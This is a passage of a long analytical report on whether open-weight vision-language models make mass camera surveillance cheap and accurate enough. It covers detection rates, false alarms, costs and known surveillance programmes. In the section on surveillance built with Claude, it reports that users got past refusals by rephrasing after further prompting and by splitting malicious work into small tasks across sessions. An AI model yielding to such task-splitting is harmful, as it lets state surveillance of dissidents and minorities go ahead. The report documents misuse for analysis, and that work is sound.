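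The probabilities also ranked frames better. A randomly chosen frame with an incident scored higher than a randomly chosen normal frame 85% of the time, compared with 72% for plain answers (counting ties as half). This measure is called the AUROC, and guessing gives 50%. Asking the models for a numerical rating was less effective. On average, they used only 13 or 14 of the 91 possible ratings from 0.0 to 9.0.

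Anyone who runs an open model can read these probabilities, while a company that sells access to a closed model may not provide them, so open models may have a small advantage. But the results are still poor for a live alarm. With one frame every ten seconds, a false-positive rate of 1% means 86 false flags a day, and at that rate the model catches a sixth of the relevant frames.

### Do closed models do better?

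Closed models can have the same weakness. Yao and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on clips of one to three seconds from two collections of surveillance video, ShanghaiTech and CHAD. Their prompts asked whether the clip showed abnormal human behaviour. Nearly all of the model's alarms were correct, but it caught at most 18% of the abnormal clips, and fewer than 5% with many prompts.

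Recall rose sharply when the prompt named the kinds of event to look for, such as fighting or theft. On three-second clips from ShanghaiTech, the best prompt raised recall from 4% to 53%, while precision fell from 100% to 81%. On CHAD, the best combination caught 34% of the abnormal clips with 90% precision. Longer, more detailed instructions often did worse than shorter ones.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the model often detects what is happening but doesn't classify it as abnormal unless prompted to. The probabilities from the open models support this. Among segments where those models answered no, those with a higher probability of yes were more likely to contain an incident. An operator can list the events that matter in the prompt, but the system may then miss events that aren't listed.

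Newer open models also tend to label videos "normal". *Federated Binary Gating with Server-Side Vision-Language Inference for Surveillance Anomaly Classification* (Puech, Thuau and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 290 test videos from UCF-Crime, asking it to sort them into four kinds of incident or "normal". The prompt told the model to choose an incident unless the video was clearly normal. It still got 95% of the normal videos right, but only 29% of the property crimes and 13% of the violent incidents.

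Those figures probably understate what the model can do. The researchers used a 64-by-64-pixel version of the videos, in which a person may be only a few pixels wide. They also counted it as an error when the model labelled a violent video as a property crime, though either label would have set off an alarm.

Very few studies compare open and closed models as alarms on the same footage. The closest is the SenseTime researchers' test, in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was better at naming the type of incident than the open models used as released. Like Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it is a cheap model built for speed. None of these studies tests a top closed model from 2026, so they can't show how much better an agency's alarms would be if a frontier company agreed to help.

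### What retraining changes

An agency that has an open model can train it further on examples of what it wants to detect. Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues (2026) did this with three open models of 2 to 4 billion parameters in *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision*. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained each model on one pass through 1,610 UCF-Crime videos, about half of them normal, which took around 40 hours on a server with two data-centre processors.

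The models then classified whole videos from the same collection, using at most 32 frames from each. The table shows the results when they were simply asked whether the video contained "any deviant, abnormal or criminal behavior".

| Model | Recall before (%) | Recall after (%) | Precision before (%) | Precision after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 96 | 95 | 71 | 87 |
| InternVL3-2B | 34 | 91 | 84 | 89 |
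| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64 | 72 | 96 | 99 |

Retraining also made the wording of the prompt less important. Before retraining, InternVL3-2B caught only one of the 140 abnormal videos when the prompt included worked examples. After retraining, it caught 83% of them with the same prompt. Its best result came with another prompt, when it caught 120 of the 140 and wrongly flagged two normal videos.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, did well without retraining, catching 87% of the abnormal videos with a precision of 94%. Cavasin and colleagues found that the same model caught only 25% of relevant frames. The results differ mainly because a whole video is easier to judge. The model sees many frames together, and one recognisable moment is enough for a correct answer.

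A live feed has no natural beginning or end, so the system has to cut it into clips. Two false alarms in a test set with at most 150 normal videos is a rate of between 1% and 2%. If the rate were the same for one-minute clips, a camera producing 1,440 of them a day would raise roughly 20 false alarms. That is far fewer than 556, and a guard with a few cameras could cope with it, but a city with 1,000 cameras would get roughly 20,000 a day.

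### New cameras and new instructions

The training and test videos came from the same collection, and a system that works well on familiar footage can fail on a new camera. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, shows how badly an older kind of detector can fail in this way. The detector stores numerical descriptions of normal frames from one place and flags any new frame that differs too much from its five closest matches.

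When the normal frames and the test frames came from the same collection of videos, the AUROC averaged 70%. When they came from different collections, it averaged 50%, no better than chance. With the alarm set to catch 90% of the abnormal frames, the detector typically raised about 32,000 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second, flagging nearly nine frames out of ten.

This result doesn't apply directly to vision-language models, which learn from pictures of many places and don't have to memorise one scene. But a retrained model could pick up quirks of its training footage. The SenseTime researchers' retrained Qwen3-VL improved much less on unfamiliar traffic cameras than on their own videos. An agency would have to test a retrained model on its own cameras before trusting the published scores.

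Operators will also want to change what the system looks for, and the usual tests of this ability are misleading. In *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*, Song and Lee (2026) examined whether a detector set to look for explosions gives explosions the highest scores or just reacts to anything unusual. Most tests don't distinguish the two, because between 79% and 96% of the frames the detector is supposed to ignore are completely normal. In two of these tests, one part of an existing detector scored almost as well as the full system, even though that part never received the user's instruction.

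In a stricter test, the researchers used videos with two or more kinds of incident. They measured how much better a model ranked one kind when the instruction named it than when the instruction named another. On videos the researchers had spliced together, Qwen3-VL-8B's AUROC was 20 to 31 points higher with the right instruction, so it did follow the instruction to some extent. On 43 real videos, its AUROC was six points lower with the right instruction than with the wrong one, and two other open models also did slightly worse.

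Forty-three videos is a small sample, but the result suggests that a guard who asks for an alarm about fights may get alarms about other incidents too. Extra software that scores the requested event against the alternatives can reduce the problem, and one such method gained 36 points on the same videos. But it needs its own training, so users lose some of the convenience of typing a request in plain language.

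### When someone acts on a false alarm

On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. The school's cameras ran Omnilert's gun-detection software, which mistook his crisp packet for a possible weapon. Police arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed and searched him, and found no weapon.

The principal told families in a letter that the district's security staff had reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no gun. But the principal had reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support.

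Omnilert's product is a specialised gun detector, so the case is weak evidence of how often a vision-language model would make the same mistake. It does show that human review, which Cavasin and colleagues rely on to catch errors, protects people only if everyone waits for the result. They are least likely to wait when the alarm is most serious, because people could die during a few minutes' delay if the gun is real.

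A government that cared little about wrongful stops could tolerate more false alarms than a school can, but it would still need people to respond to them. Patel argues that AI removes the staff shortage that used to make mass surveillance impractical. That is largely true for writing notes, but an alarm system that produces even 20 false alarms per camera each day brings the shortage back.

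## What would it cost to take notes on every camera?

At late-2026 prices, a small open-weight model could write notes on every surveillance camera in the United States for about $30 billion to $45 billion a year, roughly what Patel estimated. The cost would be far lower if the system skipped frames in which nothing had changed. A city could afford a citywide system now. For a national system, getting the footage would be harder than paying for the model, because businesses and households own most of the cameras.

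### Patel's arithmetic

Patel assumes 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of ten cents per million tokens. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so each camera produces about 3.15 million frames, or 3.15 billion tokens, which cost about $315 to process. Processing frames from all the cameras would cost about $31.5 billion a year.

This is more than the world spends on video surveillance in a year. Omdia, a market research firm, put the global market at $27 billion in 2025. But a city with 10,000 cameras would pay about $3.2 million, roughly the cost of 30 police staff at $100,000 each.

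### Are there 100 million cameras?

Patel gives no source for the number of cameras, but it is plausible. The research firm IHS Markit counted 70 million in the United States in 2018, one for every 4.6 people, according to CBS News' *Video surveillance in U.S. described as on par with China*. The firm forecast 85 million for 2021. If the total kept growing by five million a year, it reached 100 million in 2024 and is now about 110 million.

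The true number of cameras is uncertain. IHS Markit's *Video Surveillance Installed Base Report* (2019) builds on manufacturers' yearly camera shipments, so its result presumably depends on how long cameras stay in use. Biometric Update's *Global sales of video surveillance equipment projected to surpass $20 billion* says the firm's worldwide figures cover professionally installed cameras, which would leave out most doorbell and home cameras. SecurityInfoWatch's *The Smart Money* cites research in which 33% of US households with internet access owned at least one smart video product. If about 120 million US households have internet access, that adds at least about 40 million cameras.

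*United States CCTV Camera Market Size and Share Outlook*, a market report, gives a much lower count of 537,000 cameras for 48.9 million people, or one for every 91. The report doesn't give a source for this figure, which probably covers only cameras that public authorities run in large cities. At Patel's price, taking notes on those cameras would cost $169 million a year.

### What does a frame cost?

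A thousand tokens is a reasonable estimate for one camera image. Qwen3-VL's settings file on Hugging Face implies one token for each 32-by-32-pixel square, so a 1280-by-720 frame takes about 900 tokens, and a full-HD frame takes about 2,000 unless the software shrinks it first. In *Raise per-image vision soft-token budget from 280 to 1120*, lucianommartins proposed raising Gemma 4's default for still images to its highest setting, 1,120 tokens, while keeping video frames at the lowest, 70.

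Patel's ten cents per million tokens is also realistic. OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, listed the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL at eight cents on its *Qwen* page in May 2026. Doubleword, a company that hosts open models, listed Gemma 4 31B on its *Models & Pricing* page in November at 12 cents, or six cents for customers who could wait up to 24 hours for results. That delay is usually acceptable for notes meant for later searches.

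However, Patel prices only the tokens that go into the model, and hosts charge more for the tokens it writes. The table below includes the price of writing a 50-token note, or 35 to 40 words, for each frame. Besides the models already mentioned, it covers Nex-N2-Mini, which OpenRouter's *Nex AGI* page says accepts images. Its price comes from an August snapshot, modelcompare.dev's *openrouter* (2026). Gemini 4 Hydrogen is the only closed model in the table, and Willison describes it as the cheapest of Google's Gemini 4 family.

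| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | One camera for a year | 100 million cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nex-N2-Mini | $0.025 | $0.10 | $95 | $9.5 billion |
| Gemma 4 31B, within 24 hours | $0.06 | $0.18 | $218 | $21.8 billion |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | $0.08 | $0.50 | $331 | $33.1 billion |
| Gemma 4 31B, immediate | $0.12 | $0.35 | $434 | $43.4 billion |
| Qwen3.8 27B | $0.45 | $3.00 | $1,892 | $189 billion |
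| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | $5,913 | $591 billion |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $11,826 | $1.18 trillion |

The cost of using Qwen3-VL-8B is the best estimate of the price of adequate notes, because the model described surveillance clips as well as the closed GPT-5.6 Luna did. Its total is only 5% above Patel's, even with output included. Nex-N2-Mini is much cheaper, but it wasn't in any of the surveillance tests.

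The instruction to the model also counts as input. A 100-token instruction adds about a tenth to the input cost, although a program can spread that cost over several frames by sending them together. If Gemma 4 31B generated 1,100 tokens of reasoning before writing each note, the immediate price for the whole country would rise from $43 billion to about $165 billion.

At these prices, few operators would run a frontier model on every camera, even if its developer agreed. Gemini 4 Hydrogen would cost about 18 times as much as Qwen3-VL-8B. Open-weight models aren't always cheaper, since Kimi K3 would cost twice as much as Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

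### Fewer frames, smaller frames

The yearly cost of one camera in dollars is

31.5 × *s* × (*i* × *p* + *o* × *q*) / *T*,

where the system samples a frame every *T* seconds and sends a share *s* of those frames to the model. Each frame uses *i* input tokens and *o* output tokens, at prices of *p* and *q* dollars per million. The table starts from Gemma 4 31B at its immediate price, with 1,000 input tokens and a 50-token note every ten seconds, and changes only what each row describes.

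| System | One camera | City with 10,000 cameras | 100 million cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $434 | $4.3 million | $43.4 billion |
| A frame every second | $4,336 | $43.4 million | $434 billion |
| A frame every two seconds | $2,168 | $21.7 million | $217 billion |
| 280 tokens a frame | $161 | $1.6 million | $16.1 billion |
| 70 tokens a frame | $82 | $0.8 million | $8.2 billion |
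| Skipping 90% of frames | $43 | $0.4 million | $4.3 billion |
| 280 tokens, skipping 90%, results within 24 hours | $8 | $81,000 | $0.8 billion |

Shrinking the image saves only a limited amount because the note still costs the same to write. When each image is reduced to 70 tokens, writing the note costs twice as much as processing the image. Smaller images also lose details such as number plates.

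Skipping still scenes cuts the cost more without making the notes worse. The earlier car-park example skipped 55 of 60 frames, or 92%. A busy junction would allow much less skipping because something moves in nearly every frame, while an empty corridor at night might allow more than 99%. Cavasin and colleagues cite a more selective method, CPVAD, which detects the points where a scene changes and queries the model about the clips between them. On one collection of violent and ordinary videos, it reduced requests from 146,449 to 5,340, a factor of 27.

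Taking a frame every second would cost ten times as much, so an agency that wants to catch brief events on every camera can't rely on Patel's figure unless it skips most of the frames.

### How many processors would it take?

Hosted prices can differ from the cost of running a model, because a host may sell below cost to attract customers or charge a large margin. An agency that wants to be sure nobody can refuse it service would also have to run its own machines.

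Cavasin and colleagues ran their police-footage system on a workstation with a single NVIDIA RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. For an average category of crime, Qwen2.5-VL processed 156 minutes of video in 22.8 minutes, sampling one frame per second. It therefore processed 6.8 frames per second, which agrees with the 145 milliseconds per frame that the researchers logged separately.

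At Patel's rate of one frame every ten seconds, the card could handle 68 cameras. A city with 10,000 cameras would need 147 cards, and the whole country would need about 1.5 million. If a card costs $2,500 and the rest of the computer costs the same, the national hardware would cost about $7.3 billion, or $1.8 billion a year over four years. The card drew about 215 watts when sampled, so the national system would need 315 megawatts for its cards. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity would add nearly $300 million a year.

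That comes to about $2.1 billion a year, far below Patel's estimate, but the job was easier. The model answered only yes or no, in at most about five tokens. The videos were also small, typically 320 by 240 pixels, which Qwen2.5-VL turns into about 100 tokens instead of 1,000. But the program handled one frame at a time, which wastes much of a card's capacity. Software that serves many requests together would get more work out of each card.

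Suppose, as a rough guess, that using detailed frames and writing notes would take five times as long overall. Each card could then serve about 14 cameras, and the country would need 7.3 million cards. The hardware and electricity would cost about $10.5 billion a year, a third of Patel's figure, not counting buildings and technicians. The city would need 732 cards. Together with their computers, they would have a one-time cost of about $3.7 million, slightly more than a year of notes at Patel's price.

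### Does the price fall tenfold every year?

Patel expects the national cost to fall to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. This tenfold yearly decline is an old rule of thumb in the industry. The investment firm a16z described a decline of "an order of magnitude" every year, but called the future rate very hard to predict. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score. It was unsure whether the fastest declines would last.

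More careful measurements show prices falling more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined the price of tokens with the number each model used to complete a benchmark. Newer models often write far more tokens, so the price of an answer can rise even as the price per token falls. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year between April 2024 and November 2025.

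The rate depended heavily on how hard the task was. On GPQA-Diamond, the graduate science questions, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest range. If small models can already take adequate camera notes, an agency's costs may fall at closer to the slower rate. Science questions are only a rough stand-in for camera images, though.

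Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of better technology on prices from that of stronger competition between sellers. They looked only at open-weight models, which many companies can host, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Prices still fell threefold each year because of better models and software. An agency with its own processors would see its costs fall at about that rate until it replaced them, since it doesn't pay a host's profit margin that competition could reduce.

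The table applies each rate to Patel's $31.5 billion.

| Yearly fall | March 2027 | March 2028 | March 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | $3.2 billion | $315 million | $3 million |
| 5 times | $6.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $50 million |
| 3 times | $10.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $389 million |
| 1.7 times | $18.5 billion | $10.9 billion | $3.8 billion |

Cheaper chips have probably contributed little to the fall in costs. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) attributes −0.9% of the fall to graphics processors, which means they slightly slowed it. Du found that prices of the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years, or fell about 1.9-fold a year. But the trend line fits the prices poorly. Du also defined this class as models priced below 50 cents per million tokens, so a model enters the data only once it is already cheap.

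The price of any one model can stay nearly flat. In April 2026, jeongsk-2ndbrain's *OpenRouter 최근 출시 모델 가격·컨텍스트 비교* (2026) listed Gemma 4 31B at 13 cents for input and 38 cents for output. By November, Doubleword charged 12 and 35 cents for the same model. If the price had been falling tenfold a year, it would have dropped by about 70% in that time. Most of the savings come from switching to a newer model that does the same work for less, so a police force that keeps its original model would miss many of them.

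Patel's forecast for 2028 is particularly optimistic. The amount it predicts would cover little more than the electricity in the hardware estimate above, where the model processed small frames and answered yes or no. Better chips and smaller models could reduce the power needed, but power use would have to fall a lot within two years. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the notes become much cheaper by 2030, and an agency that skips still scenes doesn't have to wait until then.

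### Costs besides the model

*Bandwidth.* A compressed full-HD frame might take 200 kilobytes. Sending one every ten seconds requires 160 kilobits a second, which most internet connections can carry. Together, 100 million cameras would send 16 terabits a second. An agency could avoid most of this traffic by running a small model near the cameras and sending only the text, but it would have to maintain computers at millions of sites.

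*Storage.* At about 200 bytes a note, a year of notes takes up 630 megabytes for one camera and 63 petabytes for the whole country. At two megabits a second, 30 days of video from every camera would fill about 65 exabytes, roughly a thousand times as much as a year of notes. Omdia reports that demand from AI data centres is changing storage economics for the security industry. An agency could leave the video on the owners' recorders and request a clip when a note looks interesting, as long as the owner hasn't deleted it.

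*Integration.* Someone has to connect each camera, find out where it points and fix it when the feed fails. Older analog cameras also need equipment to convert their signal. *Video Surveillance Systems in the US* (Diment, 2025) estimates that the American industry supplying these systems has 84,874 employees and $17.6 billion in revenue. If connecting a camera took one hour, connecting 100 million would take 50,000 people working full time for a year, nearly 60% of that workforce.

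*Staff.* A log that officers search only when they have a case needs few extra people. Live alarms need many more. The lowest rate in Cavasin and colleagues' test was six false alarms a day per camera. At that rate, if each alarm took 30 seconds to check, the country would need five million staff hours a day. At $30 an hour, that is $55 billion a year, more than the model would cost. The city with 10,000 cameras would pay about $5.5 million a year. Cheaper models would not reduce this cost unless they also raised fewer false alarms.

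For a national system, access to cameras is now a bigger obstacle than the model. CBS News reported that American cameras are most common in private businesses such as hotels, restaurants and offices, whereas China's government paid for many of the country's cameras and placed them in public areas. City surveillance's share of cameras was 4.5 times as large in China as in the United States, according to TelecomTV's *The US has a security camera penetration rate rivalling China’s*. Retail had the largest share of American cameras in 2025, at 20%, according to ABI Research's *Verticalization Is Key to Video Analytics Expansion*. A government that persuaded every American shop to share its feeds would therefore still have only a fifth of the country's cameras.

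The government could pay owners to take part, but at $10 a month per camera this would cost $12 billion a year, and the price would not fall as AI improved. Many owners would still refuse. To force them to connect, the government would need legal powers and a way to enforce those powers against millions of businesses and households. An agency could avoid much of this by dealing with companies that already store or manage footage for many owners. A city that owns its cameras already has the feeds, so it can start with an open model and a few hundred graphics cards.

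## Which surveillance programmes already run on open or local models?

Mali's state intelligence service monitors the country's mobile phones with a platform that runs local models on its own computers. The best-documented camera system with an open model belongs to Verkada, an American company that makes footage from more than a million devices searchable. Other large sellers of camera search, such as Flock Safety and Hikvision, disclose much less about which models their products use.

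### Lakana 360

The Malian platform, Lakana 360, covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on customers it had banned, revealed the platform. Its builder was a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako who worked with the intelligence service and used Claude in place of a team of engineers.

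The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls. When an officer enters a phone number, a language model writes a dossier on the person who uses it. Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records, but the consultant had the court-order check switched off by default for the dossiers. Other functions recognise a speaker's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption or a VPN, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric register.

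Claude helped build the platform, but the finished system uses local models and runs on the intelligence service's own premises. When Anthropic banned the consultant's account, the consultant lost Claude's help with further development, but the platform kept working.

Anthropic doesn't name the local models. They are probably open-weight, because developers rarely share a closed model's parameters. Anthropic also doesn't report how accurate the dossiers are, and it had little way to know, because it saw the consultant's requests to Claude but not the officers' use of the platform.

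Lakana 360 is a telephone surveillance platform, so it is only indirect evidence about cameras. A call record already lists the calling number, the number called and the time, whereas a camera system has to work out what happened from pixels. In Patel's terms, the platform is closer to full surveillance than to camera note-taking, because it links records from several sources and picks out people for attention. Patel expected open models to support full surveillance by late 2027 or 2028. One intelligence service already does a version of it with local models, though ordinary database software may well do most of the linking.

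### Building with a frontier model, running on a local one

OpenAI had found a similar arrangement a year and a half earlier. Its report *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably in China, whose users were promoting a tool for monitoring social media abroad. According to their sales material, the tool looked for posts about Chinese politics, especially calls to join human rights demonstrations, and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities.

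One user asked ChatGPT to debug the tool's code. The code most often referred to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and ran it through Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer. OpenAI found no sign that the tool used OpenAI's models. It also couldn't tell whether anyone had deployed the tool, or verify the claims in the sales material, so this is evidence of how the tool was designed, but not that it worked.

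A third example comes from military work. Anthropic banned a Chinese defence researcher who had used Claude to write software for choosing which radars and air-defence sites to jam or attack first. The researcher connected the software to a model running on an internal network.

In these cases, people used a frontier company's model for the programming and chose a local model to run some or all of the system. Three cases are too few to show how common this is, and the companies probably would not have found out about anyone who also used an open model for the programming.

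### Surveillance that ran on Claude itself

Most of the other surveillance operations that Anthropic found relied on Claude for daily work or for building tools, and Anthropic mentions no local model in those cases.

| Who | What they used Claude for | Refusals that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese religious affairs intelligence desk | Dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | None |
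| Users linked to Chinese municipal police and state security | Daily briefings, monitoring of online opinion, advice on suppressing dissent that named ten private citizens | One report, which Claude then produced in another form after further prompting |
| A probable Chinese government contractor | Daily briefings based on 15 to 30 or more news articles | None |
| A Chinese operation against Uyghurs in Syria | Profiling people and trying to recruit them as informants | Covert interrogation and large numbers of fake personas |
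| Two Iranian security units | Tools for identifying people online, analysis of 155,216 tweets | Explicit profiling and propaganda, but not many of the requests for software |
| An Iranian developer | Parts of a system combining number plates with phone identifiers | None |

The religious affairs desk best supports Patel's point about staff. Anthropic reports that a single office used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that once took many teams of analysts. But those analysts had been reading text, and in none of the surveillance cases does a model describe camera footage.

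The Iranian developer's system comes closest to camera surveillance. It combines a plate reader, which records passing cars, with a device that intercepts identifiers from nearby phones. If the same phone keeps appearing with the same car, the operator can work out who uses the car even if it's registered to someone else. Claude helped design the software components, but Anthropic doesn't report that anyone put the system into use. Reading plates also doesn't require a vision-language model.

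Claude mostly refused requests whose purpose was obvious, but it was much less reliable when a request looked like ordinary programming. It refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian user, who was building spyware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. The safeguards worked less well once the user split the job into small tasks across several sessions. A search page for a police database looks much like one for a shop's customer records, so a model that sees only one small piece of the work has little evidence of its purpose.

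All the surveillance cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, not the more capable Fable or Mythos class. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* rightly concluded that governments hadn't needed Anthropic's most powerful models, but they also had little chance to use them, because Anthropic disrupted these operations between January and July 2026 and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale only in June. Still, if open-weight models are six to eight months behind, those released in late 2026 should roughly match the Claude models that these operators had early in the year.

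Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some users had switched to open-source models when the company's safeguards and bans made Claude too much trouble to use. His statement is more believable because it is awkward for a company that relies on bans, but Anthropic also competes with open models and may not mind drawing attention to their misuse. Klein didn't say how many users had switched, and the article doesn't report how well their new models worked.

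### Why most local use stays out of sight

Anthropic and OpenAI can see how people use the companies' own services. They learned about the local models in Mali and China because the developers used Claude and ChatGPT to write the code around those models. A developer who wrote the same code with an open model would not appear in either company's reports.

The known cases are therefore a minimum, and nobody can tell how many more there are. They also make frontier models look more necessary than they are, because frontier companies can discover only the operations that use a frontier model for something.

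Even then, the company may see only part of the work. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the people the company banned increasingly seemed to use several models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) made much the same point the following February. OpenAI thought measuring the effect of the social media tool would require information from others, including whoever operated the open-source models, but people who run a surveillance tool for a government have little reason to provide it.

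Anthropic published the cases it considered most notable and novel, so they are not a representative sample. Because threat reports cover people who break a company's rules, a police force that buys a surveillance product through an ordinary contract will not appear in one. Product documents, purchase records and journalists' investigations are therefore better sources for camera systems.

### Camera search in the United States

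Verkada introduced plain-language search of camera footage in May 2024. A user can type "FedEx truck on January 15" and get matching clips within seconds. Verkada's *Scaling Natural-Language Video Search* explains that the search runs on an open-source version of CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into comparable vectors. In the Stack Overflow interview *Why build your own vector DB* (2025), an engineer identified the version as OpenCLIP, which was trained by open-source volunteers.

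The camera detects people and vehicles and cuts out a sharp picture of each one. OpenCLIP turns these pictures into vectors. The system stores the vectors by organisation, date and time, so a user can limit a search to certain cameras or hours.

Cropping the image to each person avoids shrinking a whole frame until the people in it are a few dozen pixels tall. It also removes much of the surrounding scene, so the system may be worse at finding a man standing next to a white van than at finding a man in a green hat. OpenCLIP processes only still images, and Verkada detects motion with other software on the cameras.

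Verkada's system serves more than 31,000 organisations and adds over 800 million vectors a day. That is roughly 800 pictures per device each day, compared with 8,640 at Patel's rate. Verkada's record is therefore much thinner than the one Patel imagines, and because it consists of vectors rather than notes, people can search it but not read it. Customers make only thousands of these searches a day, so most of the organisations evidently don't use the feature daily.

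Verkada calls the accuracy exceptional but gives no figures. Still, it has built a commercial product on an open model, which is good evidence that such a model can search cameras on a large scale. Its customers include police. Verkada's *Smart policing* offers them searches for a person by clothing, accessories or a description in their own words, and alerts when a camera detects a match.

When Verkada introduced the search, it said it screens users' queries partly with OpenAI's moderation service, which detects offensive or harmful text. If OpenAI withdrew that service, the search would lose some of its safeguards but could still find people.

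Verkada has disclosed less about the models behind its newer features. In February 2026 it launched a system that detects behaviour such as loitering and responds with AI-generated warnings. Verkada (2026) credits "the latest large vision, audio, and language models" without naming any. The company also uses NVIDIA's Cosmos models to speed up training, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Verkada Accelerates Physical Artificial Intelligence with NVIDIA*, but that doesn't show which models run in the finished products.

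Flock Safety, best known for its number-plate readers, sells a similar search to police. Its *Flock FreeForm* gives "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" as an example query. Officers can also ask for an alert when someone matching a description appears, and can search cameras that other agencies, businesses and neighbouring properties have agreed to share. This sharing already solves part of the problem of getting footage from many owners. Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026) reports that thousands of police agencies in 49 states can search Flock's data.

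Flock has about 120,000 cameras and plate readers in the United States, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, but only the full video cameras let police search for anything in the picture. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that police had used this feature to look for people at least hundreds of times. Their searches included "person on skateboard", and some mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. The software that TechRadar describes blocks certain terms related to race, ethnicity and religion, so either Flock added the blocks later or some searches got past them.

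Flock's product page doesn't name the model behind FreeForm. WIRED journalists reconstructed parts of Flock's software from code that its website sends to users' browsers, but the published accounts of their work don't identify a model either. The model could be open, closed or Flock's own, so FreeForm isn't evidence for or against Patel's argument.

WIRED also revealed another Flock tool, OS Investigate, which can connect vehicle sightings with arrest records, emergency calls and commercial identity databases. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* reports that 19 of its ready-made prompts look for patterns, and that 14 of these need no plate, name or description to start from. One prompt finds the vehicles seen most often in a neighbourhood over the past 14 days. The tool can then attach names, addresses, relatives and phone numbers to a plate.

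Patel's full surveillance depends on joining footage to other records in this way. Flock told WIRED that the tool was still in development with a small group of police partners and might change before a wider release. The code didn't expose the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers, so outsiders can't tell how many of the prompts Flock would let an officer run.

### Chinese cameras and police purchases

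Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, launched a recorder in June 2025 that finds footage from a typed description. Hikvision (2025) calls the underlying Guanlan models proprietary. The company says that by September it had added the search to two of its main camera-management platforms, where users can also search with an image and, on one of them, by voice.

A model described as proprietary may still be based on an open one, because a company can retrain an open model and sell the result under its own name. The origin makes little practical difference to a government that buys from Hikvision. Hikvision supplies the cameras, the recorder and the model, so the government has no account that an American AI company could close.

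Chinese police forces are buying video search and large-model systems, but their purchase notices tend to list functions rather than models. *许昌市公安局视频侦查装备采购项目* (2026), a notice from the purchasing office of Xuchang, Henan province (许昌市政府采购服务中心), invites bids for police equipment worth up to 2.62 million yuan (roughly $370,000). The list includes equipment for searching very large amounts of video quickly, a portable version for individual officers, and storage. Older video analytics can also search quickly, so the notice doesn't show that the police wanted a vision-language model.

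The budget is also too small for taking notes across a whole city. If a graphics card and its computer cost $5,000 together, the budget would pay for 74 such machines. At 14 cameras per machine, the earlier rough estimate, they could cover about 1,000 cameras, with nothing left for storage. The small budget and the portable kit suggest that investigators wanted to search footage they had already collected for a case.

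Shanghai's Minhang district police planned a broader system called Huiyan ("discerning eye"), with a budget of 3.22 million yuan, according to 上海市公安局闵行分局's tender, *公安闵行分局慧眼综合场景应用系统建设项目*. Its modules cover security at major events, crime prevention and traffic, with a central hub for sensor data and an AI agent that officers can interact with. In June 2026 the police in another Shanghai district, Jinshan, invited bids for large-model equipment for a more routine purpose, reducing congestion, according to 上海市公安局金山分局's *交通治堵大模型设备采购* (2026).

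There is firmer evidence that Chinese police use open models in other work. *How Does DeepSeek Empower the Modernization of Public Security Work* (Lin, 2025) examines how police have applied DeepSeek's models to problems such as slow responses and inefficient services. Lin works at the People's Public Security University of China, which trains police. The paper is about policing in general, not video.

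### Ready-made software for open models

NVIDIA publishes software that covers most of the steps of camera note-taking. Ochoa's *Video Search and Summarization with Cosmos Reason* describes it as a reference architecture (a working design that other companies can adapt) for recorded video and live camera feeds. According to NVIDIA, version 3.1 can use a vision-language model to write dense captions and raise alerts. Version 3 came with an example for "smart cities".

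The software's NVIDIA download page lists the licences of the models it uses. These models include Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, two of those in the earlier tests on surveillance footage. The software has supported the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL since version 2.4.1. A developer can therefore get the software and a reasonably capable model together, without connecting the two from scratch.

The list also includes gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It handles only text, so it probably interprets users' questions and writes reports from the video model's notes. OpenAI released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and can't cut off someone who runs a copy.

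Another model on the list, Cosmos Reason 2, comes from NVIDIA, which built it on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, as ClearML (2026) explains in a post about its support for the software. An American agency that doesn't trust Chinese models might prefer one from NVIDIA, but an agency that bans Chinese models would have to decide whether the ban covers American models derived from them.

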